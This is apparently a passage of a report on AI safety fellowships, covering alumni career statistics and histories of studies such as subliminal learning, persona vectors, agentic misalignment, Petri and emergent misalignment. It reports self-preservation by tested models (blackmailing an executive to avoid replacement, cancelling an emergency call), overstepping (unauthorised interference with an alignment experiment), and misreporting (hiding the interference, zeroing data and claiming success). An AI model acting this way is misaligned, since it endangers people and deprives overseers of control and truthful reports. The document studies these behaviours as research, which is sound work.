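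Christopher Clay provided the most useful outside check in 2025, when he went through the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships. A third were from MATS, and the rest included people from Pivotal, PIBBSS and several governance programmes. Clay estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety, close to MATS's own figure, and that 4.5%, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. He used AI tools to extract the information and his own judgement to classify it, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and warned that the results were rough.

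| Figure | Alumni included | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40% (Anthropic, early 2026) | Previous cohorts | Received a full-time offer |
| Over 35% (Anthropic, autumn 2026) | Past cohorts | Joined Anthropic full time to work on AI safety |
| 78% (MATS, 2024) | 72 survey respondents | Had a job or internship in alignment, or did independent research |
| 80% (MATS, early 2026) | Graduated before 2025 | Worked directly in AI safety or security |
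| 75% (MATS, autumn 2026) | Graduated before 2026 | Worked in alignment, transparency or security |
| 90% (LASR Labs, 2026) | Previous cohorts | Went on to work in AI safety or security |
| About 80% (Clay, 2025) | 647 people from nine fellowships | Worked in AI safety, in Clay's judgement |

Only Anthropic's figures show how many people ended up at a particular lab. MATS counts both a job on Anthropic's alignment team and a job at a nonprofit that audits Anthropic as successes. A reader of Clay's work asked for the missing breakdown by lab and role, and pointed out that it matters a great deal to whether a programme does good. Clay's 4.5% figure provides only part of that breakdown, since it leaves out everyone on the labs' safety teams, who are probably the larger group.

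#### What counts as working in AI safety

A high retention rate can include people in very different positions. LASR says its alumni have gone to places including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's team for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and Coefficient Giving, which hires people to make grants rather than do research. It also says many alumni continue working with their supervisors or do safety research in PhD programmes.

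The 2024 MATS survey is more informative because it separates jobs from independent research. Of the 72 respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The independent group could include both people with generous grants and a clear plan and people filling time between job applications. One respondent described their current work as a project at AI Safety Camp and a short introductory fellowship they had just finished. Clay found that 11% of the people in his data did another fellowship after the one he was studying, and a loose definition of working in the field would include them during that later fellowship.

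Work for a frontier lab is equally hard to classify. Three MATS alumni said in the 2024 survey that they worked on AI capabilities (making models more powerful), although two of them answered too late for MATS to include them in its percentages. One, who described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", could reasonably have chosen a different category, as could another, who was helping start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

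#### Who answers the surveys

MATS invited all the alumni of its first four programmes to take its 2024 survey, and 46% replied. People who had left the field, or whose careers had gone badly, were probably less likely to reply. The share of alumni still in the field could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to about 90%, if none of them had. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but we can't narrow it down from the survey alone.

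MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The survey was opt-in, and MATS warned that engaged, successful alumni were more likely to answer. MATS (2026) recommended treating the results as an upper bound. The bias looks small for publications. Among respondents whose latest cohort was between winter 2023–24 and winter 2024–25, 49 of 63 (78%) reported having published since MATS. In the internal analysis of all alumni from the same cohorts, done some months later, the figure was 73%. The bias could be larger for careers, since alumni who published and then left for unrelated jobs may not want to fill in the form.

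The 2025 survey can't show how many alumni work at frontier labs, because MATS's breakdown by cohort contradicts its written summary of where respondents work. Neither version is reliable until MATS explains the difference.

MATS also asked what had made the programme useful. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 respondents), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The last three, which together received 75 mentions, are all ways of becoming known to employers. A mentor's reference matters most to people who know and trust that mentor, so alumni may find it easiest to find work among their mentor's contacts.

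Some respondents to the 2024 survey were less positive. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous job. Another found the programme slightly negative overall because it made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community. MATS deserves credit for publishing these answers.

### What would have happened without the fellowship

Even a perfect record of alumni's careers would not show what the programmes had changed. LASR looks for applicants who want to join a technical safety team within a year, and Anthropic looks for people excited about moving into full-time safety research. Many of these applicants would have entered the field without a fellowship, perhaps a year later or with a less experienced mentor.

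When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 78% of respondents thought that their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. Only 8% of those who had progressed through job interviews thought MATS had contributed nothing. But people are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise, and grateful alumni may be especially inclined to credit the programme.

A better method is to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection. If a programme scores its applicants and admits the top 100, the applicants ranked 100th and 101st are probably almost equally able and motivated. If people just above the cutoff are much more likely to be doing safety research three years later than those just below it, the fellowship is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. *College Admission as a Screening and Sorting Device* (2022)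 applies it to university admissions in Denmark, using records of how colleges ranked every applicant and how those applicants fared later.

MATS has had a suitable application score since summer 2026, at least for the Empirical track. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, a language model graded applications against set criteria. Research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. About the top 600 applicants could then apply to individual streams.

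Comparing the careers of applicants just above and just below that cut-off would not measure the fellowship's effect, because those just above it had almost no chance of a fellowship either. Mentors still had to choose about 120 people from the 600 who advanced. MATS looked at the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way and found that no stream had ranked any of them. MATS also let some people through by other routes, so the cut-off did not strictly determine who advanced.

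The waiting list is a more promising comparison group. That summer MATS put about 63 applicants on it whom mentors had ranked, but not highly enough for an immediate offer. MATS could compare them with the lowest-ranked people admitted to each stream and check on both groups after two or three years. With about 60 people in each group, chance alone could shift the difference between their retention rates by around 16 percentage points in either direction, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts to detect anything but a very large effect.

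Some evidence suggests that luck separates people near the admission cutoff, as this method requires. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that a standard coding test predicted who got into three successive cohorts but had no relationship with how mentors later rated them. All the information MATS had from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. These results cover only admitted people, whose scores were fairly similar, so any relationship is harder to detect. Still, they suggest that MATS rejects many people who would have done as well as those it admits.

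Some people on the waiting list will join Astra or the Anthropic Fellows Program instead. The comparison would then show what MATS adds over the next best option. That is useful to a donor deciding whether to fund MATS, but it would not show what the field would look like with no fellowships.

An average could also miss the most important effects. In a discussion of the summer 2023 programme, a MATS staff member thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows accounted for most of its impact. If so, a programme could have a modest effect on retention and still be worth its cost because one fellow opened up a new line of research. Comparing 60 people with 60 others would not reliably detect that effect.

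### Whether the field is training too many researchers

Demand for fellowship places has grown sharply, with applications to MATS rising from 878 for winter 2024–25 to 2,210 for summer 2026. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete a technical AI safety fellowship in 2026. That is a lot of new researchers for a small field to employ, and some people think the programmes are producing the wrong kind of worker.

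Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety in 2025, of which only three were for people who did not want to be researchers. Yet a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism had found that they most wanted to recruit people skilled in leadership, policy and dealing with the media. Clay argued that people who run organisations or work on policy have often had to qualify as researchers first, so the field gets their second-best skill. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might have been outstanding at government work, but may conclude that the field has no use for them.

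One person with long hiring experience replied that they would usually prefer a former researcher to a professional manager. They had trained technical people to manage others, but could not give a manager enough technical understanding to decide which research mattered. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, having once tried to teach mathematics to non-technical staff, who all dropped out. The first commenter also thought that training in leadership and strategy was scarce because nobody knows how to teach them.

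Both replies are arguments that research training prepares people to run research organisations. They are less convincing for jobs in politics or the media, where knowing how a ministry works may matter more than understanding neural networks.

Another criticism concerns the kind of researchers the programmes produce. A commenter on MATS's winter 2023–24 retrospective argued that the programme was designed to focus on "technical researchers that want to work at scaling labs" (frontier labs). The commenter contrasted it with ERA, a fellowship in which two-thirds of that year's fellows were to work on governance or technical governance. MATS has broadened since then, and its seven tracks for winter 2027 include one for people who want to found organisations or build up the field. Whether this answers the criticism presumably depends on how many places each track gets.

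There could be a glut of researchers even though 75% to 90% of alumni reportedly work in the field, because those figures include people doing independent research, starting PhDs or taking a second fellowship. A second fellowship isn't necessarily a bad sign. One grantmaker who commented on Clay's data thought it natural for some people to need three months to change careers and others six.

Employers complain of a shortage of researchers who can run a project with little supervision, and a few months on a fellowship usually isn't enough to train one. Junior researchers need guidance from experienced colleagues, so a small nonprofit may be unable to take on several at once even if it has the money. A frontier lab with a large safety team can take on more. If the supply of supervisors is the main limit on hiring, a larger supply of fellows will tend to increase the labs' share of the field's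 researchers, regardless of who chose the fellows' original projects.

Some alumni who tried independent research found it hard, though it would be the obvious way to keep choosing their own research questions. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and credited the friends they had made on the programme with keeping them going. Another had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had given up on short-term grants because living on them was too stressful.

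## Histories of studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program

Unlike totals of papers and jobs, the author lists, dates and follow-up papers for individual studies give some indication of where a research question came from and what a lab did with the answer. This section describes six projects, two of them software tools, that are among the best known from Anthropic's programme. Anthropic uses five of them to advertise the programme, so they are probably successes rather than typical projects.

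### Subliminal learning

AI developers often train one model on text written by another, a practice called distillation. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that the student model can acquire traits of its teacher that appear nowhere in the text.

In the owl experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers instruct the teacher to love owls, then filter out any answer containing anything but three-digit numbers and separators. They train the student, a fresh copy of the same model that never sees the instruction, on the remaining lists. They then ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is.

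The size of the effect varies widely. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers with an add-on of the size Cloud's team had used, and in 50.4% with a larger one. Changing the standing instructions in training and testing could raise the figure to 97.9%. A preference for dolphins did not transfer.

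Cloud's team also proved a theorem that helps explain why the content of the numbers may not matter. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and training then changes the teacher's parameters by a small vector d. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly Jd, where J is the matrix that converts small changes in parameters into changes in output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The inner product of that step with d is a positive multiple of ‖Jd‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls.

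This argument only works if the student and teacher share a starting point, because otherwise the student's J has no connection to the change in the teacher. It also covers only one small step, so it can't predict which traits will remain after thousands of steps.

Experiments between unrelated models had failed, which suggested that the shared starting point was necessary in practice too. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models that exist in several nearly identical versions. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

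| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

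Subliminal learning can occur between different models, but the effect is usually weak. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was still telling applicants that it occurs only when the two models share a base, a claim that is now too strong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also came out of a mentored programme, the Summer of Open AI Research run by the nonprofit EleutherAI.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns the same shift. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. Different models represent concepts differently, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

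Blank's team also concluded that the effect requires adaptive optimizers, a family of training algorithms. Nief's team found that it disappears when training changes all of a model's parameters. Tang and colleagues observed it in a small model trained without an adaptive optimizer or LoRA, so neither is always necessary.

It is also unclear how much developers should worry. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning "an unstable channel for behavioral transmission", because small changes in the instructions can remove it. But lists of numbers are unusually narrow training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that preferences can pass between different models when the teacher answers a wide range of questions, which is closer to how developers use distillation. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extended the research beyond language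 models.

#### Where the question came from

Cloud and Le were Anthropic fellows. The senior authors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic, Owain Evans of the Berkeley nonprofit Truthful AI, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. Nief's team describes the study as a follow-up to research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it misbehave much more widely. Evans's group had discovered that effect.

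The question seems to have come at least as much from a nonprofit's earlier result as from Anthropic's plans. None of the groups in Anthropic's recommended research directions mentions hidden traits passing between models, though some are very broad.

Much of the later research also happened outside Anthropic. Nief's team is at the University of Chicago, and Blank and Bhatia, whose co-authors include Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, are at Stanford. These researchers had to study open models. Cloud's team had found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which OpenAI lets customers train through its interface without disclosing how the training works.

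### Persona vectors

The direction that Blank's team found in the teacher is closely related to a persona vector, the subject of another study from Anthropic's 2025 fellowship. That study dealt with the common problem of models becoming malicious, flattering or prone to inventing facts. According to VentureBeat, this can happen because of what a user writes or as an accidental result of training.

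Researchers can treat a model's activations at any point in its network as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the persona vector for sycophancy, they begin with a plain description of the trait. An automated process uses it to produce contrasting instructions, some encouraging flattery and some discouraging it, and the model answers questions under both. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is the difference between the two averages:

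v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Researchers can then add αv to the model's activations while it writes, using a positive α to strengthen the trait or a negative α to weaken it. The Decoder reported that adding the vector for "evil" produced unethical answers, and that the method also worked for politeness, humour and apathy. To monitor a model, researchers can measure how far its activations point along v, which may reveal a personality change before it shows in an answer.

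The least intuitive use is preventative. While a model trains on flawed data, researchers push its activations towards the unwanted trait. Because the push already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the parameters. The researchers then remove the push, ideally leaving a model that has learned the useful parts of the data.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, an audit published in November 2026, found that preventative steering worked only partly. Training on data full of an unwanted trait raised the rate at which models showed it from 4–34% to 89–100%. Steering kept the models coherent but did not bring the trait back to its original level. The steering vectors also partly overlapped with the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. That overlap mostly made models safer, but not when the researchers used the sycophancy vector on a Llama model.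 Each result comes from a single run, so the exact figures could change.

Like the subliminal learning study, *Toward Steering LLM Personality* had authors from several organisations: Anthropic, two universities, Constellation and Truthful AI. But its subject was closer to Anthropic's stated interests, since the company's recommended directions had already included the effects of a model's "persona".

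In May 2025, a fellow who worked on persona vectors was also looking for features linked to misaligned personas in open models, under Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. According to *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, the project stopped when its authors learned of similar work at OpenAI. They had been excited about the idea and had some results, which they later shared. The two groups had evidently reached much the same question independently, and the fellows stopped because a lab with more resources was ahead of them.

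Another study from the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS continued this research by mapping the characters that several open models can adopt and locating the usual helpful assistant among them. Anthropic suggested that a model that starts to blackmail people in a test may have stopped playing that character.

### Agentic misalignment

The blackmail first attracted wide attention in May 2025 through the system card that Anthropic published with Claude 4. In a test, Claude Opus 4 had access to emails showing that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair.

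A month later, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published the fellowship's email experiment described earlier, in which a company executive planned to replace the model. In some versions, the model also had a goal, such as serving American interests, that its replacement would not share. In another scenario, the model could leak confidential documents. In a third, the executive was trapped in a dangerously hot server room with little oxygen, and the model could let the executive die by cancelling the automatic call to the emergency services.

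Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, reproduced the results for the models below. Each percentage is from 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Some models did much better in the server room scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 cancelled the call in 22% of runs, GPT-4.5 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. To check that the models weren't cancelling it by mistake, the researchers ran a version that gave the models no reason to let the executive die. They left out any model that still cancelled the call in more than 1% of runs.

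#### How artificial the scenarios were

The rates don't measure how often a model would blackmail somebody in an ordinary office, because the researchers deliberately removed every harmless way for the model to achieve its goal. They also put the affair and the replacement close together in the emails, which may have made blackmail seem like the obvious next step in the plot. They acknowledged both limitations. In 2025, Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use.

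When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed far more often in runs where it concluded that the situation was real. This made the behaviour harder to dismiss as play-acting, because a model that was only giving the testers what they seemed to want would probably have blackmailed more often when it concluded that it was in a test. But what a model writes about its situation does not always reliably show what drives its behaviour.

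Anthropic's own investigation later partly supported the sceptics. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs tend to in fiction. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use, so it had learned little about how to act when it controlled an email account. The model behaved worse when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. This explanation makes the original percentages less alarming as forecasts, but it points to a gap in Claude's training.

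#### What Anthropic did about it

The company first tried to reduce the misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did the right thing. The average rate in three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

The researchers also tried a less direct method, writing conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations had the same effect as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in a wider alignment assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

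According to Kutasov and colleagues, agentic misalignment was one of the first alignment problems that Anthropic actively tried to solve in its models, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the tests for it. They warned that this did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Publishing the scenarios also made testing harder, because the researchers had to experiment on models that predated the study to be sure that the training data did not mention them.

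#### New failures in 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) described new failures in more recent models. In one fictional scenario, a model helped run an alignment experiment that it had objected to because the experiment might remove its ability to report on its own internal states. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the experiment's required data with zeros, then reported that everything had worked.

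Claude models also interfered, but they told their colleagues. Opus 4.5, which had scored zero on the earlier tests, interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs. Fixing the blackmail had not made it leave decisions it disliked to the people in charge.

These numbers can't be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the other models may have looked better than they would in a scenario refined against them. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, though it hid its interference almost as often in the other eight. The 2026 study cites a real incident as a warning. After a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software project, the agent published an attack on him to make him change his mind.

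It is unclear whether the original question began with the fellows or with Anthropic's staff. The system card came out first, but the first experiments used Claude Sonnet 3.6, an older model, so the research may have been under way before anyone tested Claude 4. Lynch, who now works at Theorem, did the follow-up as part of the fellowship, with co-authors from Anthropic, MATS and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had used the first study to improve its models, and Lynch looked for problems that remained.

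### Model spec midtraining

The fellows Chloe Li and Nevan Wichers worked on a remedy for the problem Lynch had studied. Sara Price, Samuel Marks and Jon Kutasov of Anthropic advised them. Kutasov was also the first author of *Teaching Claude Why*.

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict huge amounts of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour. Some also write a model spec, a document that describes how the model should behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, training the model on many AI-written documents that discuss its spec so that it would understand the principles before seeing the examples.

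A small experiment shows why this might help. The researchers wanted a model to value affordable things, but gave it only examples of preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model could learn from these that cheap things are good, that American things are good, or only which cheeses to prefer. The researchers first trained one copy of the model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for America. They then trained both copies on the same cheese examples. The first copy favoured cheaper options when asked about art or transport, while the second became more pro-American in its political opinions.

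For a more serious test, the researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explained how fear of shutdown can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about replacement. They then tested models in scenarios from the agentic misalignment study.

| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either treatment | 68% | 54% |
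| Fine-tuning on good examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtrained models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same result. But on Qwen3-32B, ordinary fine-tuning caught up when it used enough examples that included reasoning, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. The advantage might therefore disappear at a lab that does a lot of fine-tuning, unless harder tests show a remaining difference.

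#### Did Anthropic already use the method?

*Model Spec Midtraining* appeared on 5 May 2026. Three days later, *Teaching Claude Why* described a very similar approach that Anthropic had applied to its own models, beginning with Claude Opus 4.5, which was already in use by January. In one experiment, training Claude on documents about its constitution and on stories about admirable AIs had reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

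The main technique was older still, as Anthropic's alignment researchers had published work in April 2025 on changing a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. Li and Wichers were therefore developing and testing an approach their advisers already knew well, using open models that anyone can examine. The fellows' experiments may have influenced Claude's training before publication, but given the dates, the general idea is unlikely to have come from the fellows.

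Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the published version to Gemini 3 Flash and had much more trouble than the original results would suggest. Fine-tuning on conversations helped in every alignment test. Midtraining helped in most of them, but only after many weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions of the model could list the values in the documents but did not reliably act on them. The team had more success when it began midtraining from a model that had not yet learned to chat.

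The team also used a version of Lynch's email scenarios as one of its tests. Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic, was using one Anthropic fellowship study as a treatment and another to test whether it worked. The two companies' research questions became more alike without either company controlling the other.

### Circuit tracing and Petri

The circuit-tracing library draws the attribution graphs mentioned earlier, using a method that Anthropic's researchers had devised. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who helped develop the method, then supervised the fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who built a version for open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), a separate organisation, Decode Research, made it available through the website Neuronpedia.

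The *circuit-tracer* software uses transcoders, additional networks that translate a model's activity into features that are easier to interpret. It calculates how strongly each active feature affects the others and the final answer, then removes weak connections, leaving a map that a person can read. The user can change a feature and see whether the answer changes as the map predicts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) reported that the software worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open software. It often fails to show why the model attends to particular earlier words, and large errors in the transcoders can hide important steps.

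The library spread quickly. By summer 2025, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Goodfire had worked with Anthropic and Decode on a joint report about this kind of research. Neuronpedia credited Anthropic with spending significant time helping other groups implement the method properly. EleutherAI released its own version around the same time as the fellows, so the method would probably have spread without them, though perhaps more slowly and with harder-to-use software.

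Petri, the auditing tool that MATS and Anthropic both count among their fellows' work, has had more influence on how companies test models. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "find out whether the model will help conceal fraud". One AI model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the people and software in it. The model under test responds over several turns, and a third model scores the transcript. Researchers can therefore test for a new concern in minutes instead of building a test by hand.

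Models often notice that they are being tested, which can make them behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has rewritten instructions and a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together these changes cut Claude models' remarks about being tested by a median of 47%. Some models also took fewer actions on their own initiative, possibly because the opportunities to misbehave were harder to notice, so making a test more realistic does not always make it more sensitive.

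Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute also built on Petri. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether models acting as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. The institute compared versions of the scenario with and without a threat to replace the model, to measure the threat's effect.

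In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other organisations would regard Petri's results as neutral. Meridian can now decide how the tool changes, and a government institute can use it to study questions that Anthropic did not choose. Petri is still better suited to questions that simulated conversations can answer.

### Whether fellows have contradicted Anthropic

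Several of these studies produced bad news for Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate in the table above, and Lynch's follow-up found unauthorised interference by a model that had passed the earlier tests. But neither result contradicted a claim that Anthropic still maintained, because it had already disclosed the blackmail, and *Teaching Claude Why* had warned that passing those tests did not rule out other failures.

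Li and Wichers tested a belief behind Claude's constitution, that a model behaves better in new situations if it understands the reasons for its rules. They compared a list of five rules with two longer versions, equal in length to each other. One explained the values behind the rules, and the other split the rules into more detailed ones, an approach closer to OpenAI's.

Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour. Explanations were better than detailed rules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, explanations reduced this from 20% to 2%, while detailed rules reduced it to 12%. The result gives some support to Anthropic's approach but does not show that detailed rules are ineffective. Although Anthropic staff supervised the study, it was a real test, because a better result for the rules would have been awkward for the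 company.

Jifan Zhang, another fellow, examined whether model specs are consistent. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 questions that forced models to choose between two values, such as fairness and a company's profits. They found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the specs. This challenges any company that relies on a written spec, including Anthropic, but it is a stronger argument for improving specs than for abandoning them. The co-authors included two Anthropic employees and John Schulman of Thinking Machines.

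None of these papers overturns a position that Anthropic publicly held. The clearest correction came from EleutherAI's programme and applied to the fellows' own result on whether subliminal learning requires a shared base model. One reason fellows have not overturned Anthropic's positions may be that its mentors usually co-write their papers. A fellow who disagreed with the company would have to persuade one of its employees to co-author the paper, or publish without a mentor's name.

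## Histories of studies from independent programmes

Fellows on the independent programmes can have mentors from any lab or from none, so their studies can show ideas moving in more directions than the work of Anthropic's fellows. Most of the studies described here are well known because a programme publicised them or other researchers built on them. The studies illustrate what can happen on a fellowship but don't show how often it happens.

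### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a language model to write insecure code could make it hostile to people in conversations unrelated to code. Betley works at Evans's nonprofit, Truthful AI. The group called the effect emergent misalignment, and MATS fellows were among the first to build on the finding.

The discovery was an accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Truthful AI had been studying whether models can describe habits that nobody named during their training. In one experiment, it trained models on examples of people choosing a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. When asked, one model described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the word "risk" had not appeared in the training data.

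The researchers then tried the same thing with code. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw but wasn't labelled as insecure. When asked, the model rated the security of its own code 15 out of 100. It rated its alignment 40, which made the researchers wonder whether something else had changed.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o refused to give researchers a recipe for napalm. But when they asked for its philosophical thoughts, it replied that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions like these and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

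The napalm refusal suggests that the training had not simply removed the model's safeguards. Truthful AI also compared the code-trained model with models trained to stop refusing harmful requests, and found that it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often.

The group also trained a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that most of the broad misalignment then disappeared, which showed that the code itself was not the whole cause. The model trained without the course framing seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip flawed code to an unsuspecting user. Evans told Qureshi (2026) that an assistant who is malicious about Python but ethical about everything else would be a very strange character that hardly appears in the text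 models learn from. A generally bad character is easier for the model to adopt. He added that nobody had a full explanation.

The research question came from a nonprofit, but Betley and colleagues adapted their 6,000 examples from a dataset that Evan Hubinger of the AI lab Anthropic and his co-authors published in 2024.

#### The MATS follow-up

Anna Soligo and Ed Turner worked on the question at MATS, mentored by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. They first made the effect easier to study. The original results came mainly from a commercial model whose internal workings outsiders can't examine, and many of its answers were incoherent. Soligo and Turner used small open models and replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

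A model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. The best-known account of this research, in Quanta Magazine, credited it to Imperial College London and did not mention that a fellowship, MATS, was involved.

Turner and Soligo also found that a very small change to the model was enough. They applied the smallest possible version of LoRA to a single matrix of the model's parameters. The method replaces the matrix W with W + baᵀ, where a and b are lists of numbers learned in training. For an input x, this changes the matrix's output by b(aᵀx). Because aᵀx is a single number, the change is always along one direction, b, and only its amount depends on the input. Training probably strengthened something the model had already learned, since it could hardly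 build a new personality out of one direction.

In a companion study, the fellows looked for that direction by comparing average activations, much as researchers do to find persona vectors. Adding the direction they found to a normal model made it misaligned. Removing it from models trained on other kinds of bad data made them behave better, so the different datasets had evidently caused much the same change.

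This still left the puzzle of why a model learns to be generally bad when the training data only requires it to give bad medical advice. A group of experts had failed to predict the effect in a survey registered before they saw the results. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if researchers add a penalty to the training objective:

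total loss = loss on the bad advice + λ × (KL divergence from the original model)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it penalises the model for changing its behaviour where the task doesn't require it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The general solution fitted the training data better than the other solution and was more robust to small disturbances to the model. It also had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary text. Training without the penalty therefore tends to find the general solution first.

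Soligo and Turner presented an early version as a poster in August 2025, and the finished paper appeared in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. MATS's publication list names Soligo and Turner as fellows and Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, both of Google DeepMind, as co-authors. Google DeepMind employees helped decide how to investigate the effect, but the question they were following up came from outside the lab.

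#### OpenAI's version

OpenAI published its own follow-up, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, on 18 June 2025, the same month as the fellows' first results. In it, the company acknowledged building on Betley's study.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began by testing how general emergent misalignment was. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. Wrong answers in every area produced broad misalignment. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice, which would worry developers because subtle errors are harder to find and remove.

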